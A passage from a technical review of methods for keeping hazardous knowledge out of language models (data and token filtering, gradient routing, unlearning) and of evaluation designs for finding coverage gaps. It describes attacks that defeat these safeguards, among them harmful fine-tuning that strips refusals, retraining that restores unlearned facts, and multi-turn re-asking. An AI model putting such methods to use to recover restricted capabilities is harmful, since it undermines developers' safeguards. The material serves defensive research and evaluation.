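$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$$

Both terms use the same eight harmful prompts, chosen at random from part of a public list. The anchor term keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply close to those of the original model. The path term trains the model to give a full refusal, because a model may begin to refuse and then give a harmful answer. After training on general harmful data, five models with no defence complied with an average of 95.1 per cent of harmful code requests. With both terms, the average was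 23.1 per cent, and the models refused only 2.7 per cent of harmless questions.

Eight prompts were enough to protect refusals on hundreds of requests that the company hadn't listed. A few examples seem to be enough to remove or preserve refusals on many other requests, and the outcome depends largely on who controls the training. Once the weights are published or stolen, the attacker can leave out the two extra terms.

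## Does removing data before training avoid the coverage problem?

Removing forbidden material before training does not avoid the coverage problem when developers lack the real forbidden documents. An attacker cannot restore material that a model never learned, but developers first have to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents. They use a filter, a program that decides which documents to drop. Without the real forbidden documents, they have to build the filter from a proxy, and whatever it fails to recognise goes into the training data.

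### What a filter lets through

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{forbidden documents removed}}{\text{all forbidden documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{forbidden documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a keyword list meant to find hazardous biology had 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision. If a collection contained a million forbidden documents, the list would remove 980,000 of them and leave 20,000. It would also remove about 1.25 million harmless documents, since the forbidden ones would be 44 per cent of the roughly 2.23 million it removed.

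The keyword list's precision is probably much lower on real training data, because hazardous documents are rare on the web but made up more than a third of the test set. The list removed 8.42 per cent of the main training documents. When O'Brien and colleagues ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents with a cut-off of 0.5, it classified only 0.94 per cent of the main training documents as hazardous. By that standard, about eight in nine of the removed documents were harmless.

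The recall figure is even less certain, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords. It therefore measures recall only on the proxy. A forbidden document that uses other terms could go undetected, and the test would not count it as a miss.

### Deep Ignorance

The collection was the forget corpus that accompanies WMDP, which contains 24,453 biology papers. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of them and checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

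O'Brien and colleagues made two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every flagged document. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training. For the final 50 billion, which include more science, it sends flagged documents to the classifier, which can restore them. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the classifier might have missed the same knowledge in other formats. To reduce this risk, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, which varied the format but added no facts.

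They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. A model can score 46 per cent on the original WMDP biology test by always choosing the longest answer, so they used two stricter versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. The other leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both. All figures in the table are percentages.

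| Filter | WMDP, stricter multiple choice | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The weak filter did not noticeably reduce general ability, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training. Both filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. On multiple choice they scored about ten points above chance, which could reflect remaining knowledge or just good guessing.

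As in the unlearning experiments, the forget corpus and the test share a source, because the corpus includes papers used to write the test questions. The scores therefore show only that a filter can remove the kind of material it was built to find.

The evidence on harmful fine-tuning is stronger. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the forget corpus for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and report that the models resisted this training throughout. Earlier defences typically failed within several hundred steps. Training on harmless encyclopaedia text also left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid the Circuit Breaker defence.

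In tests, representation noising resisted attacks more easily when they used data similar to the defence's own training data. A filtered model is harder to defend against an attacker who has the filtered data, because training on it restores exactly what the filter took out. If the filter missed a subject, though, the model may already have learned it, in which case the attacker doesn't need to train anything.

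O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training data, and note that WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to create.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget corpus, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaker largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held when fine-tuning was combined with supplying the abstract. A filtered model may also deduce some missing facts from the facts it learned, as models can after unlearning.

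Replacing the removed papers with false ones didn't help. Training the filtered models on deliberately incorrect biology, written by a language model, often raised their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at guessing.

Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can become inclined to comply with harmful requests without seeing any particular document.

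### Filtering tokens

A harmless document may contain a short forbidden passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from brief quotations in English documents. They therefore filter individual tokens. In their experiments, medicine is the forbidden domain and biology is a related domain that is permitted. The models have between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

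The labels came from features inside an existing language model that respond to medical text. A token was labelled medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label was then extended to adjacent tokens that activated any of them. A small classifier trained on these labels marked the medical tokens in the training data. The model trained on this data either learned nothing from predicting the marked tokens or saw a placeholder instead of them.

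With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Compared with undoing RMU by fine-tuning, undoing the placeholder method took 13 times as much medical text, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

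Rathi and Radford also tested poor labels by flipping some at random, and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text if the model was large enough to learn the permitted subjects from what was left. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking tokens than those trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on labels from a small, weak one outperformed it, but document classifiers trained this way did worse than the classifiers that supplied their labels.

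This is encouraging for a developer whose labels are inaccurate, but less so for one whose labels omit part of the forbidden domain. Random errors still leave correctly labelled examples of every medical topic, but a proxy may contain none for some topics. Rathi and Radford describe the classifier's objective as a proxy because it finds text about medicine, which isn't always the text that improves a model's medical ability. They also labelled the data with models far more capable than the ones they trained, which a developer of the most capable models can't do.

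### Gradient routing

A filter has to recognise a forbidden document to keep the model from learning it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to tolerate some failures of recognition. The developer trains on the forbidden data too, but confines what the model learns from it to a few chosen weights and deletes those weights afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, present an improved version called selective gradient masking:

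1. Before training, set aside a small part of every layer for forbidden knowledge. In the main experiments this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units, which process each token.
2. Sort the training data into labelled forbidden examples, labelled permitted examples and unlabelled examples.
3. For a forbidden example, compute the gradient as usual, then set it to zero for every weight outside the dedicated part. Only the dedicated weights change.
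4. For a permitted example, switch off the dedicated weights, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. For an unlabelled example, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, set the dedicated weights to zero.

The 2024 method blocked gradients at the activations, which also altered the updates to other weights. Forbidden examples still changed some weights that the developer would keep.

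### Absorption

The fifth step seems to leave a gap, because an unlabelled forbidden example can change any weight. Absorption is the tendency of such examples to be stored in the same removable parameters as the labelled ones. The gradient of a single hidden unit suggests why this might happen. Let a_i(x) be the unit's activation on example x, and δ(x) the error signal that reaches it from later layers. The gradient for the unit's outgoing weights is

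$$\nabla_{w_i} L(x) = a_i(x)\,\delta(x)$$

Suppose the forbidden domain is Spanish. Dedicated units that have learned from labelled Spanish text will tend to be active on unlabelled Spanish text also, so their weights get large updates from it. As these units improve the model's Spanish, the error shrinks and the other weights have less to learn. Both effects depend on the unlabelled text activating the dedicated units.

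Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They switched off the masking and divided the size of the gradient on each group of weights by the size of those weights. For the dedicated weights, this ratio was much larger on Spanish text than on English text, as absorption predicts.

The other weights, however, received updates of similar size from both languages, with those from English only slightly larger. Direct tests found very little leakage, although such similar updates would suggest a considerable amount. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the updates probably matters as well as their size. This model had also trained with every Spanish story correctly labelled, so the measurement indicates where a new unlabelled example would be stored, not what happened to unlabelled examples during training.

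### Removing Spanish

For the direct tests, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They defined leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

A filter has a leakage of 1, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the masked model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is a leakage of 0.007. Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 per cent unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

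Masking made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter did, but the model's English was only as good as a filtered model's four fifths of the way through training. If a filter finds every forbidden example, masking has no advantage in removal. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate because it has its own vocabulary and grammar, whereas a biology article shares most of its language with articles on medicine.

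### Removing biology

The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's automated topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology accounted for 3.7 per cent of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

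The table shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on each subject. A higher figure means a greater loss of knowledge, and a negative figure means a gain.

| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

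The filters improved general knowledge because the models spent the saved training time on other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, and the masked model was always worse at biology than models that were equally good at other subjects. It also lost much more knowledge of related subjects than the weak filter did. Absorption may be partly responsible, because 90 per cent of the non-biology articles were unlabelled. The dedicated weights could have learned some medicine and chemistry from those articles, and the final deletion would then have removed that knowledge.

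Shilov and colleagues next trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model on biology. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking. Masking was therefore about seven times as resistant to relearning as RMU, but only slightly more resistant than the weak filter and no more resistant than the strict one. They also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training had stopped early, so that all had similar general knowledge. The masked model at first relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, which suggests that masking had removed some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

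### Larger models and missing labels

A model with 254 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to 5 billion parameters with a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted domain. Text from a restricted domain always trains that domain's modules, but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The developer can later switch off the modules for any combination of domains, for example to give virology knowledge only to approved users.

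The tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. When the labels were complete, GRAM removed each domain about as well as filtering did. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods left them further behind an unfiltered model on the removed domains. This may be partly because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more facts specific to a domain.

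The runs with growing model sizes assumed that every label was correct, so they give little evidence of how a large model would respond to the documents a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research which found that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If ordinary forbidden documents behave similarly, the 20,000 that escaped the filter in the earlier example could be enough to influence a large model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering improved with scale even with an imperfect classifier, but they also warn that much larger models might learn from a few missed examples.

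Roland and colleagues tested missing labels on models with 800 million parameters by labelling only half the training data. On the restricted domains, the model trained with GRAM performed as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, while the model trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. GRAM clearly limited performance more, but they have not yet tested whether absorption is the reason. Alex Cloud, who led the 2024 work, co-wrote both later papers, so those papers are not independent replications.

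*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, with models including one of 8 billion parameters. When a detector flags an unwanted behaviour, the method updates only the removable weights, at double strength. The method is for removing behaviours, and it also depends on someone being able to detect examples of them.

### Unlabelled data of another kind

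In the experiments on missing labels, the unlabelled data closely resembled the labelled data. The unlabelled Spanish stories belonged to the same set of translations as the labelled ones, and the unlabelled documents in the GRAM experiment came from the same collections as the labelled documents. Wikipedia is a partial exception because some biology appears in articles about other subjects, but the labelled articles still covered the whole field.

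A developer with only a proxy may have labelled examples of some forbidden subjects and none of others. For example, the labelled examples might all be about viruses, while the training data also contains unrecognised instructions for making a chemical weapon. If those instructions don't activate the dedicated weights, the rest of the model will learn them as it learns permitted text, and deleting the dedicated weights won't remove them. Masking would then do no better than a filter that missed the same documents. Unlabelled text about another virus would probably activate the dedicated weights more, but how much more is unknown.

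Researchers could adapt the Wikipedia experiment to measure this by labelling articles on animals as forbidden, leaving those on plants unlabelled, and testing how much botany the model still knew after the deletion. They could then repeat the test with subjects progressively further from the labelled ones.

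## Which evaluation designs reveal gaps in coverage?

One way to look for a coverage gap is to label animals as forbidden and then test the model on botany. Other designs vary the sensitivity of the tested facts, the wording of the question, the conversation before it, or the model's weights. A restriction can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, RMU blocked nearly all direct questions about the Challenger accident but hardly any reverse ones.

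### Checking the proxy against withheld questions

The most direct check compares results on the proxy with results on real forbidden material. For WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. They tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on both the withheld and the public questions, before and after unlearning. Their unlearning method, CUT, shifts the activations on forget text in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. The models' accuracy was similar on the two sets of questions, both before and after unlearning, and Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

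This is rare direct evidence about substitution, but it shows only that a low public score went with a low private score for these two models and this method. The same project produced both sets of questions, and some papers in its forget set may have covered the private questions as well as the public ones. The private set also has only 122 questions, so a measured accuracy of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the check could miss a modest coverage gap.

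Broad damage could also explain the result. Zephyr lost much of its introductory virology in the same experiment, and a model that has lost virology as a whole will do badly on dangerous virology even if the proxy was poor. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to block the forbidden domain, but the private score has to be read alongside the score on related subjects that are permitted. The check also covered only biology, so it doesn't show whether WMDP is a good proxy in cybersecurity or chemistry.

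### Auditing the forget set

*SHRED* compares the forget set with the test by searching the forget corpus for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared in the corpus for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions, but for only 46.1 per cent of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

Many of these matches are weak evidence of shared knowledge. The audit examined five of the cybersecurity matches by hand and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge. Another paired "special" in an answer about passwords with "specially" in a text about graphics memory on phones. From this sample, the audit estimates that the corpus contains the knowledge needed to answer about 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions.

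That estimate is very rough. Finding one genuine match in a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 72 per cent, which would put the share of all questions with genuine matches between almost zero and a third. The audit didn't inspect any biology matches, so nobody knows how many of those are incidental. Word matching can also miss real overlap, for example when a text explains the same idea in different words.

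The audit is compatible with the private-set check, because Li and colleagues compared two sets of test questions, while the audit compared a test with the training text. But the audit does change how to interpret a low score. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy fell from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent, which is about the level of guessing. If the corpus covered only a small share of the answers, most of this drop must have come from suppression that spread beyond the corpus. It might have spread to the dangerous parts of the field or to computer security as a whole, and Zephyr did lose much of its permitted knowledge of computer security.

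A low WMDP score is evidence that a model can't easily answer questions in the domain, but not that the contents of the forget set are gone. Similarly, a small drop in the score doesn't show that the contents remain. The unlearning method that *SHRED* proposes lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points, which could mean either that the method failed or that it removed the corpus without affecting much else.

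### Leaving out a subdomain

A developer with no access to private questions can still hold out part of the proxy. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposes leaving one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the data used to build a defence against harmful fine-tuning, then attacking the defended model with examples from that category. If the attack succeeds, the protection probably depended on having examples of each category.

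The paper also recommends a harder test, in which the task changes as well as the subject. For example, the developer might build the defence with toxic text for the model to continue, then attack it with harmful questions and answers. The harder test matters because representation noising held up against withheld categories but largely failed against data from another source.

Neither withholding a category nor changing the task measures how far the real forbidden domain is from the training data. A withheld category may still share its style with the others. Changing the task removes some of that similarity, but makes a failure harder to interpret because several things change at once. Categories can also overlap. If a question about stealing a pet counts as both animal abuse and theft, leaving out one of those categories doesn't remove the question from the training data.

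This design reveals more if the developer leaves out each category in turn and reports the worst result as well as the average. An average over 14 categories can look good even if one of them has no protection, and the forbidden domain may resemble that one. The developer can also sort the categories by how similar they are to the training data. If protection weakens steadily as similarity falls, there is some reason to expect it to be weaker still for a domain less similar than those tested.

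### Retraining on some facts and testing others

All the tests so far judge a model by what it says or does, so they can't tell whether missing knowledge has gone or is only hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for this. It has four steps:

1. Choose forbidden facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
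2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

The facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, so retraining on T shouldn't teach the model any answers in V. But it may undo whatever was stopping the model from answering. If accuracy on V rises, the most natural explanation is that the facts were still in the weights.

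Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose the training data had said 1949. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should be no different in any predictable way. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means that the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, is zero:

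$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so retraining serves as an estimate. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers to Llama-3-8B. They kept only settings that lowered accuracy on permitted knowledge by at most 5 per cent. They unlearned the facts as plain text, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, using 628 facts for T and 157 for V. Their measure of success was

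$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. This rate can overstate how much knowledge remained, because guessing also produces correct answers. If the original model scored 70 per cent on a four-choice test, a model with the knowledge completely removed would still score about 25 per cent by guessing, a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would correspond to a score of about 62 per cent, which is 81 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score, so the removal would still be very poor.

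Retraining does not always recover the information. One of the four datasets consisted of invented names and birthdays that the experimenters had taught the model by fine-tuning. A reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. Roger reports in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that with the duplicates fixed, retraining recovered nothing from this dataset, while the results for the three datasets of pre-training knowledge stayed the same.

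This correction matters for much of the evidence on unlearning, including the experiments on invented authors. Facts added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts repeated many times in pre-training, so a method that removes invented facts might only hide real ones.

### When retraining teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that retraining might improve a model's score on V even if the model had never learned the facts. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about authors not covered in the fine-tuning. The model must have learned patterns in the questions or answer options that made guessing easier.

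The birthdays dataset had a check against better guessing, but such a check is harder to run for facts learned in pre-training, because any capable model will have been trained on many of the same facts. Some of the recovery that Deeb and Roger measured could therefore have come from better guessing, though it would be surprising if all of it did. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zephyr, after unlearning with RMU, answered 29.9 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Further training on five examples, none from the forget set, raised this to 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. Five examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of other questions.

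Tests that search automatically for a prompt that recovers forgotten knowledge have a similar problem, because the prompt itself might supply the answers. Feng and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can hold roughly 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55 per cent of the biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain them. They also optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, and that prompt raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. This result may overstate the problem, as the prompt could have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Still, teams running such a search should first try the resulting prompt on a model that never learned the facts.

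Later experiments use a model that never saw the forget set as a control. *SHRED* retrained several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions they were supposed to have forgotten. The average probability of the correct answer on the forget set rose by 0.67 after RMU, 0.47 after NPO and 0.15 after the paper's own method, compared with 0.05 in the control. Only the rise beyond 0.05 is evidence of hidden knowledge, which leaves 0.62, 0.42 and 0.10.

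Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Retraining restored forgotten knowledge after many unlearning methods, but a model trained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50 per cent accuracy. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses harmless retraining data that doesn't overlap with the target, and also reports that unlearned models tend to recover the target. Ideally, a model trained without the forget set would not.

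If retraining doesn't bring the facts back, the model may have lost them, or the retraining may have been too short or in the wrong format. Feng and colleagues found that models usually needed fewer examples to relearn when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A team should therefore try several formats and learning rates before concluding that the facts are gone.

### Changing the conversation

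Most unlearning tests score only a model's first answer to each question, but chatbot users can object, ask again or talk about something else first. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether such interaction brings back forgotten knowledge. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then asked the models the WMDP biology questions. In one condition they asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. In another they told the model when it was wrong and prevented it from choosing the same option again.

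The table gives accuracy in per cent. NPO here includes a retain loss. The last column shows general knowledge on MMLU, measured with single questions.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | After excluding a wrong answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 | 57.4 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.4 | 52.8 | 70.9 | 30.0 |
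| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 81.9 | 55.2 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.5 | 36.6 | 63.2 | 23.5 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 55.8 | 54.3 |

Accuracy for Llama with NPO doubled after a request to reconsider that contained no information about the answer, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Excluding a wrong answer helps somewhat, so guessing would reach 50 per cent, but models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO scored well above that. One explanation is that unlearning trained these models to favour a particular letter whatever the question. Excluding that letter would then reveal the answer they would otherwise have given.

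Pan and Wang conclude that single-question tests overestimate forgetting. I agree, but the last column weakens the evidence. After gradient ascent or NPO, the models scored close to chance on general knowledge, so they had apparently lost the ability to answer almost any multiple-choice question at the first attempt. A developer who had checked for general damage would have rejected these models before starting a conversation.

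RMU did much better on general knowledge and stayed close to guessing on biology, but this doesn't show that it removed the biology knowledge. When told that its answer was wrong, Llama with RMU changed it only 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for the original model. Pan and Wang call this rigidity and warn against mistaking it for forgetting. Excluding the wrong answer forces the model to change it, and even then RMU's accuracy was only slightly above chance. Deeb and Roger nevertheless recovered most of the knowledge by retraining models treated with RMU. RMU thus seems to keep the knowledge out of the model's answers while leaving it in the weights.

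Pan and Wang also held a conversation with the model about other questions before asking the one they scored. These conversations covered either biology or sociology, in multiple-choice or open format. For Llama with NPO and a penalty on drift from the original model, biology accuracy rose from 25.8 to 33.0 per cent after multiple-choice questions on biology, and to 33.4 per cent after multiple-choice questions on sociology. The sociology questions raised accuracy just as much, so the rise can't have come from hints about biology. The original model also improved by 2 to 7 points after a conversation, so part of the rise may be the usual benefit of practice.

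A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation would miss over-forgetting triggered by earlier turns. MMLU accuracy for Llama with RMU fell from 55.2 to 23.0 per cent after a conversation about biology, but rose to about 61 per cent after one about sociology. A few biology questions were apparently enough to make the model no better than guessing on the questions that followed.

The study tested only two mid-sized models with multiple-choice questions, so it can't show how often a model would reveal forbidden facts in open conversation. *K-Bench* (2026) goes further by testing 13 unlearning methods in agentic deployments, where a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It points out that methods that alter a model's weights rely on the assumption that held-out questions are enough to detect remaining knowledge.

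### Counting leaks

Results also depend on how the team turns answers into a score. Suppose each wording of a question has a probability p of leaking a fact, and the team tries n wordings. If the wordings are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each wording of a question has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the fact, a user who tries 15 wordings has a 54 per cent chance of getting it. An average over wordings would report a leak rate of only 5 per cent. The worst-case scoring that Peleg and colleagues use avoids this problem.

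In practice, leaks under different wordings aren't independent. If the same facts leak under every wording, the worst-case rate is also 5 per cent, and if no fact leaks under more than one wording, it is 75 per cent. The team can't calculate the worst-case rate from the average, so they have to measure it.

Worst-case scoring doesn't work with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 98.7 per cent chance of being right at least once in 15 independent attempts. Open questions mostly avoid this, but errors by the judge build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of answers as leaks, about 14 per cent of forgotten facts will appear to leak at least once in 15 attempts. Running the same questions on a model that never learned the facts measures this false-positive rate.

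A test with no leaks at all also leaves some uncertainty. If n independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 tests, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. At that rate, someone who asked 100 independent questions would have a 63 per cent chance of making the model fail at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 tests without a failure.

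This holds only if the 300 tests are independent. If they consist of 15 wordings of each of 20 facts, and a fact tends to leak under all its wordings or none, the team has effectively run only 20 tests. The limit is then about 14 per cent.

The limit also applies only to questions drawn the way the test questions were. If nobody wrote a question about one branch of the forbidden domain, the result does not cover that branch, however many tests the team runs. The nuclear classifier's synthetic prompts had this weakness because they could reflect only what the agency was able to share.

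### Controls

A low score on forbidden questions can mean that a restriction works or that the model is broken. In a demonstration, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* trained a defended Llama-2 model on harmful answers. After 75 steps, the model's harmfulness score was 1.22 out of 5, the same as the original safe model's, but its answers had become strings of unconnected words. The defence had preserved the model's performance on ordinary text before the attack, so a check at that point would not have revealed the problem.

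A team therefore needs to test general abilities after every step that changes the model or the conversation, and to read some of the answers. It also needs to test permitted subjects at several distances from the forbidden domain, as in SUITE, because an average over distant subjects can hide lost ability in a closely related one.

The most informative control is a reference model that was never trained on the forbidden domain. It provides a baseline for successful restriction, including how often a model without this training will guess correctly or pick up answers during retraining. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with a range of retrained reference models, because results vary between training runs. Many unlearned models gave answers that suggested successful forgetting, but their internal activations differed from those of the reference models. This difference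 is a reason to test whether retraining restores the knowledge, though it doesn't show that anyone could extract it.

Reference models are expensive to train, and a developer who can't see the forbidden data may not be able to make a good one. If the developer removes only documents that resemble the proxy, the reference model will still learn whatever the proxy missed. It would then have the same coverage gap as the restricted model, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the gap. An older model can serve as the reference if its training ended before the forbidden material became available. Phi-1.5 filled this role for the invented authors. Otherwise, someone with access to the real material would have to search the training data for it.

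### The designs compared

| Design | What it varies | Gap it can expose | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld private questions | How sensitive the facts are | Real forbidden facts that survive although the proxy is blocked | Whether a low score reflects selective removal or broad damage |
| Audit of the forget set | The text compared with the test | Test questions that the forget set never covered | What the model still knows |
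| Held-out category | Subject | Protection limited to the categories used in training | Transfer to a domain unlike any of them |
| New source or task | Format, style and task | Reliance on features of one dataset | Which of the changes caused a failure |
| Retraining on separate facts | The weights | Knowledge that is hidden but still stored | Removal, if nothing returns |
| Reworded, indirect and reverse questions | Form of the question | Answers blocked only for familiar questions | Facts that none of the questions reach |
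| Longer conversations | What comes before the question | Knowledge that returns, or abilities that collapse, after earlier turns | Whether the knowledge has left the weights |
| Worst-case scoring | Number of attempts | Leaks that an average conceals | Real leaks as opposed to guesses, without a reference model |

### A protocol for private testing

A developer that can't see the forbidden data may still be able to work with a cleared party, such as a government agency that holds the material lawfully. The designs above suggest how the two could divide the work. As far as I know, nobody has published a test that combines all of those designs.

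1. **The two sides agree on the rules before training.** They decide what counts as a leak, how much general damage is acceptable and what result would stop a release. Otherwise, it is tempting to adjust the thresholds once the scores are in.
2. **The cleared party writes the private questions from the real material.** It shouldn't start from the developer's proxy, because the questions would then inherit the proxy's gaps. It covers every branch of the domain and writes direct, indirect and reverse versions of each question. About 300 unrelated facts would be enough to set a limit of 1 per cent if none of them leaked.
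3. **The developer tests the proxy on its own.** It leaves out each category in turn, tries data from another source and checks how much of the public test the forget set covers. These tests are cheap and can reveal a poor proxy before the cleared party spends any time on it.
4. **The developer fixes the restricted model and hands it over.** The cleared party also receives the original model, a reference model if there is one, and questions on permitted neighbours. It runs everything on its own premises.
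5. **The cleared party discards questions that the original model can't answer in any form.** A model can't forget what it never knew, and including these questions would make the restriction look better than it is.
6. **The cleared party scores all the models on the same questions.** It uses both single questions and longer conversations, and reports worst-case results as well as averages.
7. **The cleared party retrains copies of the restricted model.** It trains one copy on half of the private facts and tests the other half. It trains another on the developer's public proxy and tests all the private facts, to see whether an outsider could bring them back without any secret data. It repeats the retraining with the reference model, then destroys every copy that has learned private facts.
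8. **The cleared party returns only broad results.** It might give the number of leaks in each branch, with margins of error, but not the questions or answers.

For the scores in step 6, a simple measure of coverage is

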